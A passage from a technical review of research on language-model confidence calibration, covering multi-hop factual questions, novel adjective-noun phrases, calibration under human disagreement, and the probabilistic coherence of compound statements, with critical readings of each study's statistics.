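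A model may not use the separate steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick analysed correct answers from one Llama 3 model and found that in 82% of them, the internal trace of the intermediate result was either strong or nearly absent. It was nearly absent when the intermediate result was a film's director. If a model goes straight from a film to its director's birth year, its confidence in the director's name may have little to do with its confidence in the year.

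### Confidence measured on multi-hop questions

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, measured verbalized confidence on three collections of multi-hop questions (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue) and, for comparison, on two collections that mostly ask for a single fact (Natural Questions and TriviaQA). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, answered 500 questions from each collection without looking anything up and gave each answer a confidence between 0 and 1.

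They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn a high reward. For a stated confidence $p$, the reward was $2p - p^2$ if the answer was right and $-p^2$ if it was wrong. If the model is right with probability $q$, its expected reward is $2pq - p^2$. This is highest when $p = q$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

The table gives results before and after this training. The average confidences are calculated from the averages that Guo and colleagues report for right and wrong answers. The values before training are approximate because they use the overall average for right answers, about 0.93, for every collection.

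| Questions | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.9 → 68.4 | 0.91 → 0.48 | 0.242 → 0.211 |
| Natural Questions | 46.5 → 48.2 | 0.91 → 0.50 | 0.367 → 0.033 |
| HotpotQA | 35.7 → 35.6 | 0.88 → 0.38 | 0.459 → 0.085 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 22.4 → 28.0 | 0.85 → 0.44 | 0.407 → 0.164 |
| MuSiQue | 12.1 → 14.4 | 0.82 → 0.23 | 0.543 → 0.089 |

Before training, the model's confidence fell on multi-hop questions, but much less than its accuracy. Between TriviaQA and MuSiQue, accuracy dropped by 52 percentage points and average confidence by about 8. Even the wrong answers on MuSiQue had an average confidence of 0.81.

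The true ECE before training was probably higher than the figure in the table. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the averages but not in the ECE. Guo and colleagues report an average confidence of 0.869 and an accuracy of 0.345, which require an ECE of at least 0.52, but the ECE they report is 0.383. They may have used a more lenient standard of correctness for the ECE than for accuracy.

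Their figures for 2WikiMultihopQA also vary. In a comparison with other calibration methods, ECE falls from 0.357 before training to 0.036 after. In a comparison of reward designs, apparently on the same questions, it falls from 0.647 to 0.133. Both show a large improvement, but its size is uncertain.

After training, confidence followed accuracy much more closely. Confidence still varied too little between collections, so the model was underconfident by about 0.21 on TriviaQA and overconfident by about 0.16 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Guo and colleagues don't state which questions they used for this training, but they describe some multi-hop questions as "in-distribution", which suggests that the training included similar ones. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about new kinds of combinations.

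Discrimination improved too. Before training, average confidence was only 0.09 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Afterwards, the difference was 0.18 on MuSiQue, 0.24 on HotpotQA and 0.36 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

Changing how confidence is measured can also reduce confident errors, without training. On 2WikiMultihopQA, 88.5% of the untrained model's wrong answers had a confidence above 0.5. When Guo and colleagues measured confidence with P(True) instead, that share fell to 39.7%.

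They also trained a separate version of the model to write a marker in its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. This training used about 11,000 prompts in the style of TriviaQA. The marker appeared in 44% of the model's responses on TriviaQA and 95% on MuSiQue, so this signal did respond strongly to the harder questions. But on MuSiQue it accompanied 95% of the wrong answers and 85% of the right ones, so it was little use for telling them apart. On 2WikiMultihopQA it was much more selective, at 74% and 17%. (The MuSiQue figure for right answers is based on only 33 questions.)

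### Missing facts or failed combinations?

None of these results isolates the effect of combining facts. An accuracy of 12% on MuSiQue could mean that the model rarely knew all the facts it needed. In two examples, a model was missing one of the facts. Asked where the founder of the National Women's Party was born, the model trained to mark uncertainty correctly identified Alice Paul but didn't know her birthplace. The model trained to state its confidence answered with confidence 0.9 that two French films came from different countries, because it thought that one was Belgian.

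Researchers could separate the two causes by measuring confidence in each step too, as with the pieces in CompoST. HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions are available with their steps. For questions whose steps the model gets right, researchers could then check whether it is less confident in the combined answer than in each step, and whether that confidence is low enough to match its accuracy. Whether these confidences are consistent with each other is a separate question from whether they are calibrated.

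The questions also may not have been new to Llama 3.1. All three multi-hop collections were public years before its release, so its training data may have included some of the questions or the text they were based on.

### Does one extra fact increase confident errors?

*Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) claims that giving a model one correct fact needed for a three-step question makes it confidently wrong more often. The paper proposes that the fact anchors the answer, and the model then fills in the remaining steps from memory more confidently. If this is right, having part of a chain could be worse for calibration than having none of it. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its evidence for this claim is weak.

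The main experiment used 160 three-step MuSiQue questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each question, a search system added five passages to the prompt. Lathkar tested four versions of each prompt, with the correct answers to none, one, two or all three steps.

Lathkar compared each answer's confidence with a label marking whether a second search system, which follows links in a graph of facts, gave a better answer than the first. The score is the AUROC for predicting this label from confidence. A score above 0.5 means that confidence tended to be higher on questions where the second system did better, whereas ideally it would be lower.

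| Facts supplied | Score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.613 | 0.008 |
| One | 0.656 | 0.0006 |
| Two | 0.595 | 0.020 |
| Three | 0.536 | 0.21 |

The claim depends on the rise from 0.613 to 0.656, but Lathkar doesn't appear to have tested that difference. The p-values only compare each score with 0.5. With 99 questions on which the other system did better and 61 on which it didn't, a standard formula gives each score a standard error of about 0.045, slightly more than the rise. Because the same questions appear in both conditions, the estimate of the difference could be more precise than this implies, but only a paired test would show whether the difference is more than chance.

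The label also doesn't show whether an answer was wrong. If both systems gave useless answers, the question counts as one on which the other system did no better. This probably happened often. On these questions, the first system's answers averaged a word-overlap score of 0.195. The average would have been at least 0.38 if all 61 of its answers in that group had matched the reference.

Lathkar also fixed the labels before supplying any facts, so an answer that became correct thanks to the extra fact kept the original answer's label. The score with one fact therefore compares confidence in the new answers with the quality of the old ones. The fixed labels also make the result with three facts hard to interpret. The answer to the third step is normally the answer to the whole question, so the model could copy it. Its confidence then unsurprisingly had little to do with how well two search systems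 had done earlier.

An AUROC can't measure how often a model is confidently wrong, even with better labels, because it depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. If the extra fact lowered confidence on the 61 questions where the other system did no better, the score would rise even if the model became no more confident in any wrong answer.

This experiment estimated confidence from the wording of the answer. An answer scored higher if it had fewer hedging phrases and more names. Adding a correct name to the prompt could easily lead to more names in the answer, which would raise the score even if the probability the model gives to its answer stayed the same.

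Lathkar also reports results under several other conditions, and one fact lowered the score in most of them. The second measure in the table is also based on wording, but it includes features such as the answer's length and whether the answer mentions the people and things in the question.

| Condition | No facts | One fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, three steps | 0.613 | 0.656 |
| The same answers, second measure of confidence | 0.616 | 0.589 |
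| Claude Sonnet, three steps, no passages | 0.594 | 0.534 |
| Claude Sonnet, two steps | 0.682 | 0.676 |
| Claude Sonnet, four steps | 0.672 | 0.649 |
| Claude Sonnet, two-step HotpotQA questions | 0.444 | 0.405 |
| Claude Haiku, three steps | 0.570 | 0.526 |
| The same answers, second measure of confidence | 0.614 | 0.662 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three steps | 0.616 | 0.591 |

The score rose in only two of the nine comparisons. Lathkar's explanation is that the effect appears once a model has about a third of the facts, rounded down, and that weaker models need more. But this rule predicts a rise with one fact on four-step questions, where the score fell. Chance is a simpler explanation, given how many conditions there were and how small the effect was.

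Two further results use better measures of confidence. In one, Lathkar sampled three answers to each question from GPT-4o and measured how much they agreed. Adding one fact increased agreement by 0.027 (p = 0.069) on questions where the other system had done better, and made almost no difference on the rest. This fits the claim, but the answers given with the added fact may have agreed more because more of them were right.

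In the other, GPT-4o rated its own confidence out of 5 after receiving one fact, and the score was 0.684. This gives some support to the broader idea that confidence can be misleading on three-step questions, but a single score isn't enough to establish that the extra fact caused it.

The broader idea also needs more support. In Lathkar's main observations, which used the second measure of confidence, the score for three-step questions without extra facts was 0.702. On 200 questions from another part of MuSiQue, it was only 0.531, which was not significantly different from 0.5. Lathkar attributes the weaker result to shorter reference answers, which make the labels less reliable.

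Among Claude Sonnet's wrong answers on MuSiQue, the share with a confidence above 0.6 was 33% for two-step questions, 48% for three-step and 30% for four-step. By this measure, longer chains did not consistently make the model less confident when it was wrong, although the measure's reliance on wording still limits this evidence. Testing the claim about the extra fact would require calculating this share in each condition and marking every answer again after the prompt changes.

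## How do models judge phrases that combine familiar words in new ways?

Missing facts are less of a problem when a phrase combines two common words, such as "homemade cat", because a model has almost certainly seen both words many times. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, tested language models on such phrases, including many that never occur in a large collection of web text. The best models judged the unseen phrases about as well as common ones. They had more trouble with phrases that people disagreed about, and calibration needs a different definition for those.

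### Is a homemade cat still a cat?

The models had to answer questions of the form "Is an {adjective} {noun} still a {noun}?" Linguists call the inference subsective when the answer is yes, as with a yellow flower, and privative when it is no, as with a counterfeit dollar bill. The answer doesn't depend on the adjective alone. People usually accept that a fake watch is a watch, and many doubt that a homemade cat is a cat. To answer, one has to work out what the adjective changes about the thing and whether the noun still applies.

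The same three researchers had already collected human answers. They paired each of 102 nouns with six typically privative adjectives (artificial, counterfeit, fake, false, former and knockoff) and six typically subsective ones (homemade, illegal, multicolored, tiny, unimportant and useful). They kept the 798 pairs that made sense, and about 12 people rated each one on a five-point scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes".

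Of these pairs, 180 never occur in C4, a large collection of web text. C4 stood in for the models' own training data, which was undisclosed, so the 180 pairs are only presumed to be new to the models. People's ratings varied about as much on these pairs as on common ones, so a model that matched people would have no general reason to be less certain about a pair just because it was new.

### Accuracy on common and unseen pairs

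Ross and colleagues tested open models released in 2023 and 2024. Each prompt contained five solved examples, and the model's rating was whichever of the five possible answers it gave the highest probability.

The first experiment tested 28 phrases, each in two short stories that determined the correct answer. In one story about a "fake concert", a band claims tax losses for a concert that never took place. In the other, a political party disguises a fundraiser as a concert and hires a real band. When asked whether the fake concert was a concert, a model was right if it answered "no" for the first story and "yes" for the second, whether it said "probably" or "definitely".

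The second experiment used all 798 pairs without a story. There was no single right answer, so a rating counted as a match if it fell within one standard deviation of the average human rating. The table gives the percentage of right answers or matches. "Common" means the pair was in the most frequent quarter.

| Rater | Story, common | Story, unseen | No story, common | No story, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
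| People | 80 | 79 | 94 | 93 |
| Qwen 2 72B Instruct | 80 | 83 | 95 | 97 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 80 | 75 | 89 | 91 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 80 | 75 | 80 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 60 | 58 | 74 | 79 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 70 | 42 | 82 | 72 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 60 | 67 | 71 | 52 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 50 | 50 | 39 | 27 |

The results with stories can't show much about novelty, because only six of the pairs were unseen. Those pairs gave 12 questions, so each answer changes the score by 8 percentage points. A version of Llama 2 7B without instruction tuning got 60% on common pairs and 92% on unseen ones, but the difference is probably due to chance.

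The results without stories are better evidence, and they only partly support Ross and colleagues' conclusion that even the smaller models handled unseen pairs as well as common ones. The conclusion holds for both Llama 3 models and Qwen 2, and roughly for Mixtral. But the three Llama 2 models scored 10 to 19 points lower on unseen pairs, too large a gap to attribute to chance with 180 unseen pairs. Novelty may not be the cause, since the two groups contain different adjectives; "unimportant", for example, has no common pairs.

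The standard for a match is also lenient. Answering "Definitely yes" for every typically subsective adjective and "Unsure" for every typically privative one matches people on 88.5% of the pairs. Only Qwen 2 72B Instruct and the two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 did better. "Unsure" is often close to the average rating because people's answers fall on both sides of it.

### What calibration means when people disagree

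If a question such as "Is a fake crowd still a crowd?" has no single right answer, comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy doesn't work. One alternative is to treat a confidence of 0.6 in an answer as correct if 60% of people would give that answer. The model is then judged against the whole distribution of human answers to each question.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that ECE can be misleading when people disagree and the majority's answer is counted as correct. They used sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, for which 100 people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A predictor that reproduced the human votes exactly had an ECE of 0.25. Its top answer always matched the majority, so its accuracy was 1, but its average confidence was only 0.75 because people disagreed.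 RoBERTa, a network from 2019, matched the majority on only 74% of the items but had a better (lower) ECE of 0.14.

The proposed measures compare the model with people on each question. One is the difference in entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are. Entropy is 0 bits if everyone gives the same answer and about 2.3 bits if five answers are equally common. Another is whether the model ranks all the answers in the same order as people do. The strictest is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and people's probabilities for each answer.

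Ross and colleagues use a similar measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. With $H$ for entropy in bits, $P$ for the human distribution and $Q$ for the model's, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}.$$

For example, suppose 60% of people answer "yes" to a question, 10% "unsure" and 30% "no". The table compares three possible models. The ECE values hold if every question in the test has this distribution and "yes" counts as correct.

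| Model's probabilities (yes, unsure, no) | ECE against the majority | Entropy minus people's entropy (bits) | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.96 | 0.14 |
| 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The first model picks the most common answer and has the best ECE, but it shows almost none of the disagreement among people. The second has the right amount of disagreement but ranks the wrong answer first. Only the third matches people, and its ECE is poor. No single column is enough to show these differences. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) reports both JSD and the difference in entropy because JSD alone can't show whether a model is more or less certain than people.

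Adjusting a model to improve its expected calibration error (ECE) may therefore do little to bring its probabilities closer to people's judgments. Baan and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which uses a single constant to make all of a model's probability distributions more even or less even. It reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance from people's judgments only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer predictions were very far from people's judgments, but fewer matched them almost exactly.

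### How well the models matched the spread of ratings

Ross and colleagues compared whole distributions on the adjective-noun pairs, using the probability each model gave to each of the five ratings. The table gives the average JSD from the human ratings, where lower is better. The last row is for the simple rule described above.

| Source of the ratings | Typically privative | Typically subsective | All pairs |
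|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 70B, pretraining only | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Qwen 2 72B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Equal probability for every rating | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Simple rule | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

The two tests can give very different results for the same method. For typically privative adjectives, the simple rule always answered "Unsure", which was within one standard deviation of the human average 78% of the time, yet the rule was the furthest from the human distribution.

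The two instruction-tuned models did very well on typically subsective adjectives, where people mostly agree. But on typically privative ones, they did worse than a baseline that gives every rating the same probability. Llama 3 70B Instruct put too much probability on "Definitely yes", and neither model used "Unsure" as people did. The version of Llama 3 with only pretraining was much closer to people's ratings on these adjectives. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar advantage for models with only pretraining on factual questions.

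In a regression on Llama 3 70B Instruct's JSD for each pair, the model matched human ratings less closely when those ratings were more spread out, but how common the pair was had no detectable effect. Unseen pairs had an average JSD only about 0.01 higher than the most common ones, after allowing for the type of adjective and the human ratings (p = 0.36).

Unusual inferences were also difficult. People's ratings of "homemade cat" were spread evenly over the four lowest ratings, while Llama 3 70B Instruct gave nearly all its probability to "Definitely yes".

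People may disagree because they imagine different things. To imitate this, Ross and colleagues had Llama 3 70B Instruct write 12 short stories about each pair and then rate the pair in each story. For "fake crowd", one story was about hired actors and another about mannequins, and the model rated only the actors as a crowd. The method also helped with "homemade cat", because some of the stories were about cats made of cloth or cardboard. But over all the pairs, it matched people less well than the model's own probabilities did (0.24 against 0.17, where lower is better). Many sets of stories lacked variety, and those about a "fake concert" all had essentially the same plot.

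### Could the models be relying on analogy?

A model could judge a new phrase by comparing it with phrases it already knows, rather than by combining the meanings of its words. For example, it might treat a counterfeit scarf as a scarf because a counterfeit watch is a watch and both are accessories. Its confidence might then reflect how closely the new phrase resembles known ones, which would be misleading whenever the resemblance is superficial.

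In *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025) built a program that works only by analogy. It stores the human ratings for 279 common adjective-noun pairs. Given a new pair, it finds up to five stored pairs with similar words and predicts the new pair's ratings from theirs. They tried three ways of measuring similarity, and the choice made little difference.

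On the unseen pairs, the program's best JSD was 0.25, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3 70B Instruct. The two also failed on different pairs, with the program's JSD explaining only 12% of the variation in Llama's (the paper's conclusion gives 16%).

They also asked 143 people to judge 96 of the pairs by analogy. In 56% of responses, participants found an analogy. Most of the ratings were similar to the original ones, but a few pairs, such as "homemade money", were rated very differently. The harder it was to find an analogy for a pair, the further its ratings moved from the original ones.

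Ross and colleagues conclude that analogy can't fully explain the judgments of either people or models, and *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs* (Ross, 2025) repeats this conclusion. The evidence is stronger for people, who could use any analogy they could think of. The analogy program had only 279 pairs to draw on, while a language model is trained on far more phrases. A program with more pairs might come closer to Llama's results.

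### Newer models on everyday inferences

More recent models also differ from people when the answer is uncertain. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) had 25 to 30 people rate the likelihood of each of 210 possible effects of everyday situations from 0 to 100. One such effect was worse traffic than usual after an accident on the highway. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each effect 30 times.

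The models agreed with people about effects that people found very likely or very unlikely. They rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale, so they matched people worst on the effects in between, where people also disagreed most. A second group of people did not have this difficulty matching the first group's ratings.

The models' repeated answers also varied less than people's, and for Gemini 3 this was true of every item. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, garbled the text before the answers varied as much as people's. Having the models answer as different characters had little effect, and more reasoning didn't significantly change their typical ratings. Pooling the answers of all eight models brought them closer to people's, but a second group of people came closer still.

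Kamath and colleagues connect the lack of middling ratings with overconfidence. This is plausible, but we can't check whether the ratings were too extreme because the items have no known outcomes. The lack of variety in a model's repeated answers is weaker evidence of overconfidence. If an accident slows traffic 70% of the time, a model that answers 70 on every attempt is calibrated about traffic, even if people's answers range from 40 to 95. Its answers would fail only to show how much people disagree, which it wasn't asked to estimate. A fairer test would be to ask the model what share of people would give each answer.

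Gemini 3 tended to write longer reasoning for items that people disagreed about more (a correlation of 0.50), but the correlation was only 0.14 for GLM-4.6.

These items come from COPA, a collection published in 2011 that most models have probably seen in training, so they don't test new combinations. The study does show, however, that the difficulty with uncertain judgments persists in models newer than Llama 3. In a preliminary test on 30 of the items, Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave the same number in all 30 attempts at an item, and it rarely reasoned before answering. Sampling agreement would therefore be close to 1 for most of these items, however much people disagreed about them.

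## Do probabilities for compound statements agree with those for their parts?

Testing calibration requires correct answers, or at least human judgments, but testing coherence requires neither. A model's probabilities are coherent if they follow the rules of probability. For example, a model that gives "it will be foggy" a probability of 0.3 can't coherently give "it will be foggy and wet" a probability of 0.4. The best recent models rarely make this mistake, but several of them still give a compound claim a different probability from the one implied by their answers about its parts.

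### The rules

For any two statements A and B,

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0,$$

where "A or B" means that at least one is true. Adding P(A) and P(B) counts the cases where both are true twice, and subtracting P(A and B) corrects for this.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to A, 0.5 to B, 0.4 to "A and B" and 0.8 to "A or B". If the first three are right, the probability of "A or B" should be 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7, which is 0.1 lower than the model's figure.

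Coherence also limits the probability of a new combination without determining it. "A and B" can't be more probable than either part, which is called the conjunction rule, or less probable than P(A) + P(B) − 1. If A has a probability of 0.6 and B has a probability of 0.5, the probability of "A and B" can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

### Errors that the identity misses

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events, half about the weather on a random day in England in 2025 and half about politics, technology and the economy. The researchers asked the models separately for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other, then combined the answers into eight expressions that should all equal zero.

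Identities with as many plus signs as minus signs, including the one above, averaged close to zero, while those with more plus signs were positive. People's judgments show the same pattern. The larger models were more coherent than the smaller ones, but none was fully coherent.

One explanation is that the models pull every probability towards 0.5, as if combining a few observations with a prior belief centred there. If the underlying probability is $\theta$, the number of observations is $N$ and the strength of the prior is $\beta$, the average judgment is

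$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}.$$

With $N = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, this is $0.8\theta + 0.1$:

| Statement | Underlying probability | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| A or B | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| B but not A | 0.2 | 0.26 |

Four of the five judgments are wrong, but the identity still holds because 0.58 + 0.50 − 0.34 − 0.74 = 0. The errors show up only in an identity that adds and subtracts different numbers of terms. P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) should be zero, but here it is 0.10. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would also satisfy the first identity, so passing that test alone is weak evidence that a model's probabilities are consistent.

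A pull towards 0.5 would also make a model overestimate unlikely combinations. With the same values, it would estimate 0.14 for a combination with a probability of 0.05. However, Zhu and Griffiths note that random noise in each judgment would explain their results about as well. They also didn't check whether the pairs of events were new to the models.

### Newer models

*OptimismBench* (2026) tested the conjunction rule on five more recent models. In English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. This is a lenient test, since a model fails only if it rates the compound above one of its parts. The same five models did much worse when a dose was increased, moving their probabilities in the wrong direction in 28–33% of cases.

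In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) applied stricter tests to two models, the open Qwen3.8-27B and the commercial Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels. For example, one sentence might follow from another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked the models whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied.

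Exactly one label applies, so the probability of "Y and Z" is zero, and the probability of "Y or Z" should equal the sum of the probabilities of Y and Z. The Qwen figures below use the probability of the first token of the model's answer.

| Check | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of "X" plus "not X" from 1 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| Sum of the three labels | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
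| "Y or Z" minus the sum of "Y" and "Z" | 0 | −0.137 | −0.041 |

The last row understates Qwen's error because positive and negative errors partly cancelled. The average absolute error was 0.158 for Qwen and 0.138 for Jev.

Some of Qwen's incoherence came from how Li and colleagues obtained the probabilities. By the first-token measure, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When it stated its probabilities, it leaned slightly towards accepting both, and the average distance of their sum from 1 fell to 0.122. Qwen also ran with reasoning turned off, so it might be more coherent in ordinary use.

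These tests can reveal one kind of miscalibration without an answer key. Since one label in three is right, a model's probabilities for single labels should average 1/3 whatever the right answers are. Jev's averaged 0.380, which is about 0.05 too high.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) comes closest to testing new combinations. Some of its questions concern multi-hop claims in which invented names replace the real ones, so that models can't answer from memory. The prompt contains reports on each part of the claim from sources that vary in reliability. In separate conversations, the model gives the probability of the whole claim, of the part that links the others, and of the whole claim both if that part is true and if it is false.

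The whole claim is false if the linking part is false. If a model gives the linking part a probability of 0.8, and gives the whole claim 0.5 assuming the linking part is true, then it should give the whole claim 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Potash measures any gap between the model's direct answer and this product in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A direct answer of 0.5 would be too high by 0.41 on this scale.

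The questions with a hidden factor to infer also included fault diagnosis and the reliability of sources. Across all of these questions, GPT-6.1 Sol had an average gap of 0.08 and Claude Opus 5.5 had an average gap of 0.12, both below 2 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, at 0.37.

The gaps were much larger on multi-hop claims when the prompt described the reliability of the evidence only in words. They reached 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 0.11 and 0.08 on fault-diagnosis questions that also used words. The verbal descriptions alone therefore don't explain the large gaps. Novelty may not explain them either, because the multi-hop claims also had a more complicated structure and Potash did not compare them with familiar claims.

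On multi-hop claims, Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to rate the whole claim too high relative to its parts, but Gemini tended to rate it too low.

For every model, a larger gap was a useful warning that the direct answer tended to be less accurate, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly inevitable, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap doesn't show which estimate is wrong. Where Gemini's gap was above 0.5, the estimate built from the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer was closer on average.

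Some incoherence is only random variation in a model's answers, which averaging several answers would reduce. Gemini and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26, but when Potash reworded the questions, most of GLM's gap was random variation, while much of Gemini's persisted across wordings.

### Recovering probabilities from a model's internals

A model might represent more coherent probabilities internally than it states. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) looked for such probabilities in Gemma 2 9B, using questions about dice. Each question about an event, such as rolling a 5, was paired with one about its complement, rolling any other number.

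A second network compressed the model's embedding of each question, which is the list of numbers that represents it in the final layer, to ten numbers. This network was trained, without using true probabilities, to rebuild the original embedding from the ten numbers and to produce the embedding of the complementary question when the sign of the first number is flipped. The first number can then serve as log-odds, because opposite values give probabilities that add up to 1. For instance, 1 corresponds to 0.73 and −1 to 0.27.

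The table gives results for 480 questions about kinds of dice roll that were not in the second network's training data. Gemma itself may have seen similar questions.

| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by Gemma | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Stated, then each divided by the pair's sum | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.101 |

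The recovered probabilities were more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate, and simple division made the stated ones at least as coherent. Asking Gemma about both events in one prompt, and letting it reason first, worked better than either method, bringing the sums almost exactly to 1 and reducing the error to 0.07.

The method generalized better than a linear probe trained on the true probabilities. The probe was almost perfect on its training questions, but on the new ones its predictions had a slightly negative correlation with the truth.

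Results from earlier layers show that coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. On the training questions, probabilities recovered from layer 19 were about as coherent as those from the final layer, but their correlation with the truth was −0.79 instead of 0.83. The method had reversed the probabilities, tending to give high values where they should have been low and low values where they should have been high. A coherence check can't detect this error, because swapping the probabilities of an event and its complement leaves their sum unchanged.

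Zhu and colleagues tested only complements. They suggest extending the method to "A and B". Applying it to new combinations would require this extension.

### Compound answer options

One can ask a model only about the parts of a compound statement and have a program do the logic. Junias and Pacheco did this in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026), using multiple-choice questions whose options join two simple answers with "and", "or" or "neither/nor". One question is what you would use to write on a whiteboard, with options such as "a marker and chalk" and "a marker and a dry-erase pen". Exactly one of the four options is right. One set of questions tests common sense and the other tests reading comprehension.

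They compared four ways of measuring the model's confidence in each simple answer:

- Paired choice puts "chalk is suitable" and "chalk is not suitable" in the same prompt as options A and B, and compares the probabilities of the two letters.
- Separate true-false questions ask about each statement alone and compare the probabilities of "True".
- Sampling repeats the paired question five times and counts how often the model chooses each statement.
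- Verbalized confidence asks for a rating of each statement from 0 to 10.

The program then selects which simple answers to treat as right so that total confidence is as high as possible, subject to the logic of the options and the rule that exactly one option is right.

For example, suppose the simple answers have confidences of 0.9 for a marker, 0.8 for a dry-erase pen, 0.6 for chalk and 0.1 for a crayon. The options are marker and chalk, marker and pen, chalk and crayon, and pen and crayon. Accepting everything above 0.5 would make the first two options right. Rejecting chalk leaves only "marker and pen" right and reduces the total the least, from 3.2 to 3.0, while rejecting the pen would reduce it to 2.6. The program therefore chooses "marker and pen".

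The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the answer choices. These scores are close to the percentage of right answers. The last row shows the best result from asking the model to choose an option directly.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | Llama 3.1 8B, reading | Llama 3.3 70B, common sense | Llama 3.3 70B, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired choice | 75.8 | 72.2 | 77.8 | 81.4 |
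| Separate true-false | 73.9 | 66.8 | 78.2 | 84.0 |
| Sampling | 71.7 | 66.9 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Verbalized | 53.5 | 48.0 | 72.4 | 78.6 |
| Direct choice | 48.3 | 47.6 | 59.5 | 61.9 |

Paired choice worked best for the 8B model, beating the other methods on common sense by 1.9, 4.1 and 22.3 points. For the 70B model, separate true-false questions worked slightly better. Verbalized confidence was much worse than the other methods for the 8B model but competitive for the 70B model.

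Paired choice had its greatest advantage over direct choice on "neither/nor". On common sense, the 8B model scored 75.1 with paired choice but at most 13.9 when it chose directly, below the 25 or so expected from guessing. Its direct choices didn't follow from its own judgments of the parts. It may often have chosen options with plausible parts and overlooked the "neither".

Some of the improvement depends on the format of the test. Multiplying the confidences of the parts already gave 72.2 on common sense. Adding the rule that only one option is right raised this to 75.8, mostly because of "or" questions. In these, a simple answer that appears in two options must be wrong, or both options would be right. Outside multiple-choice tests, there is usually no such rule.

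Junias and Pacheco also recalibrated the confidences of the simple answers using training questions with known answers. The best method reduced the Brier score of these confidences on common sense from 0.192 to 0.146 but raised the F1 score only from 75.8 to 77.0. The program outputs a choice without a probability, so the study doesn't show whether confidence in the compound options would be calibrated. It also doesn't establish that the pairings were new to the models, though many probably were.

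### What coherence can and cannot show

Researchers can test coherence on a new combination without knowing the correct answers, as long as they know how the combination is logically related to its parts. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to the statement that Hamlet's country is Denmark, and 0.95 to the statement that Denmark's capital is Copenhagen. To be coherent, it must give a probability of at least 0.90 to both being true. Together they imply that the capital of Hamlet's country is Copenhagen, so that statement must also get at least 0.90. If the model gives it 0.3, its probability for the combination is inconsistent with its probabilities for the parts.

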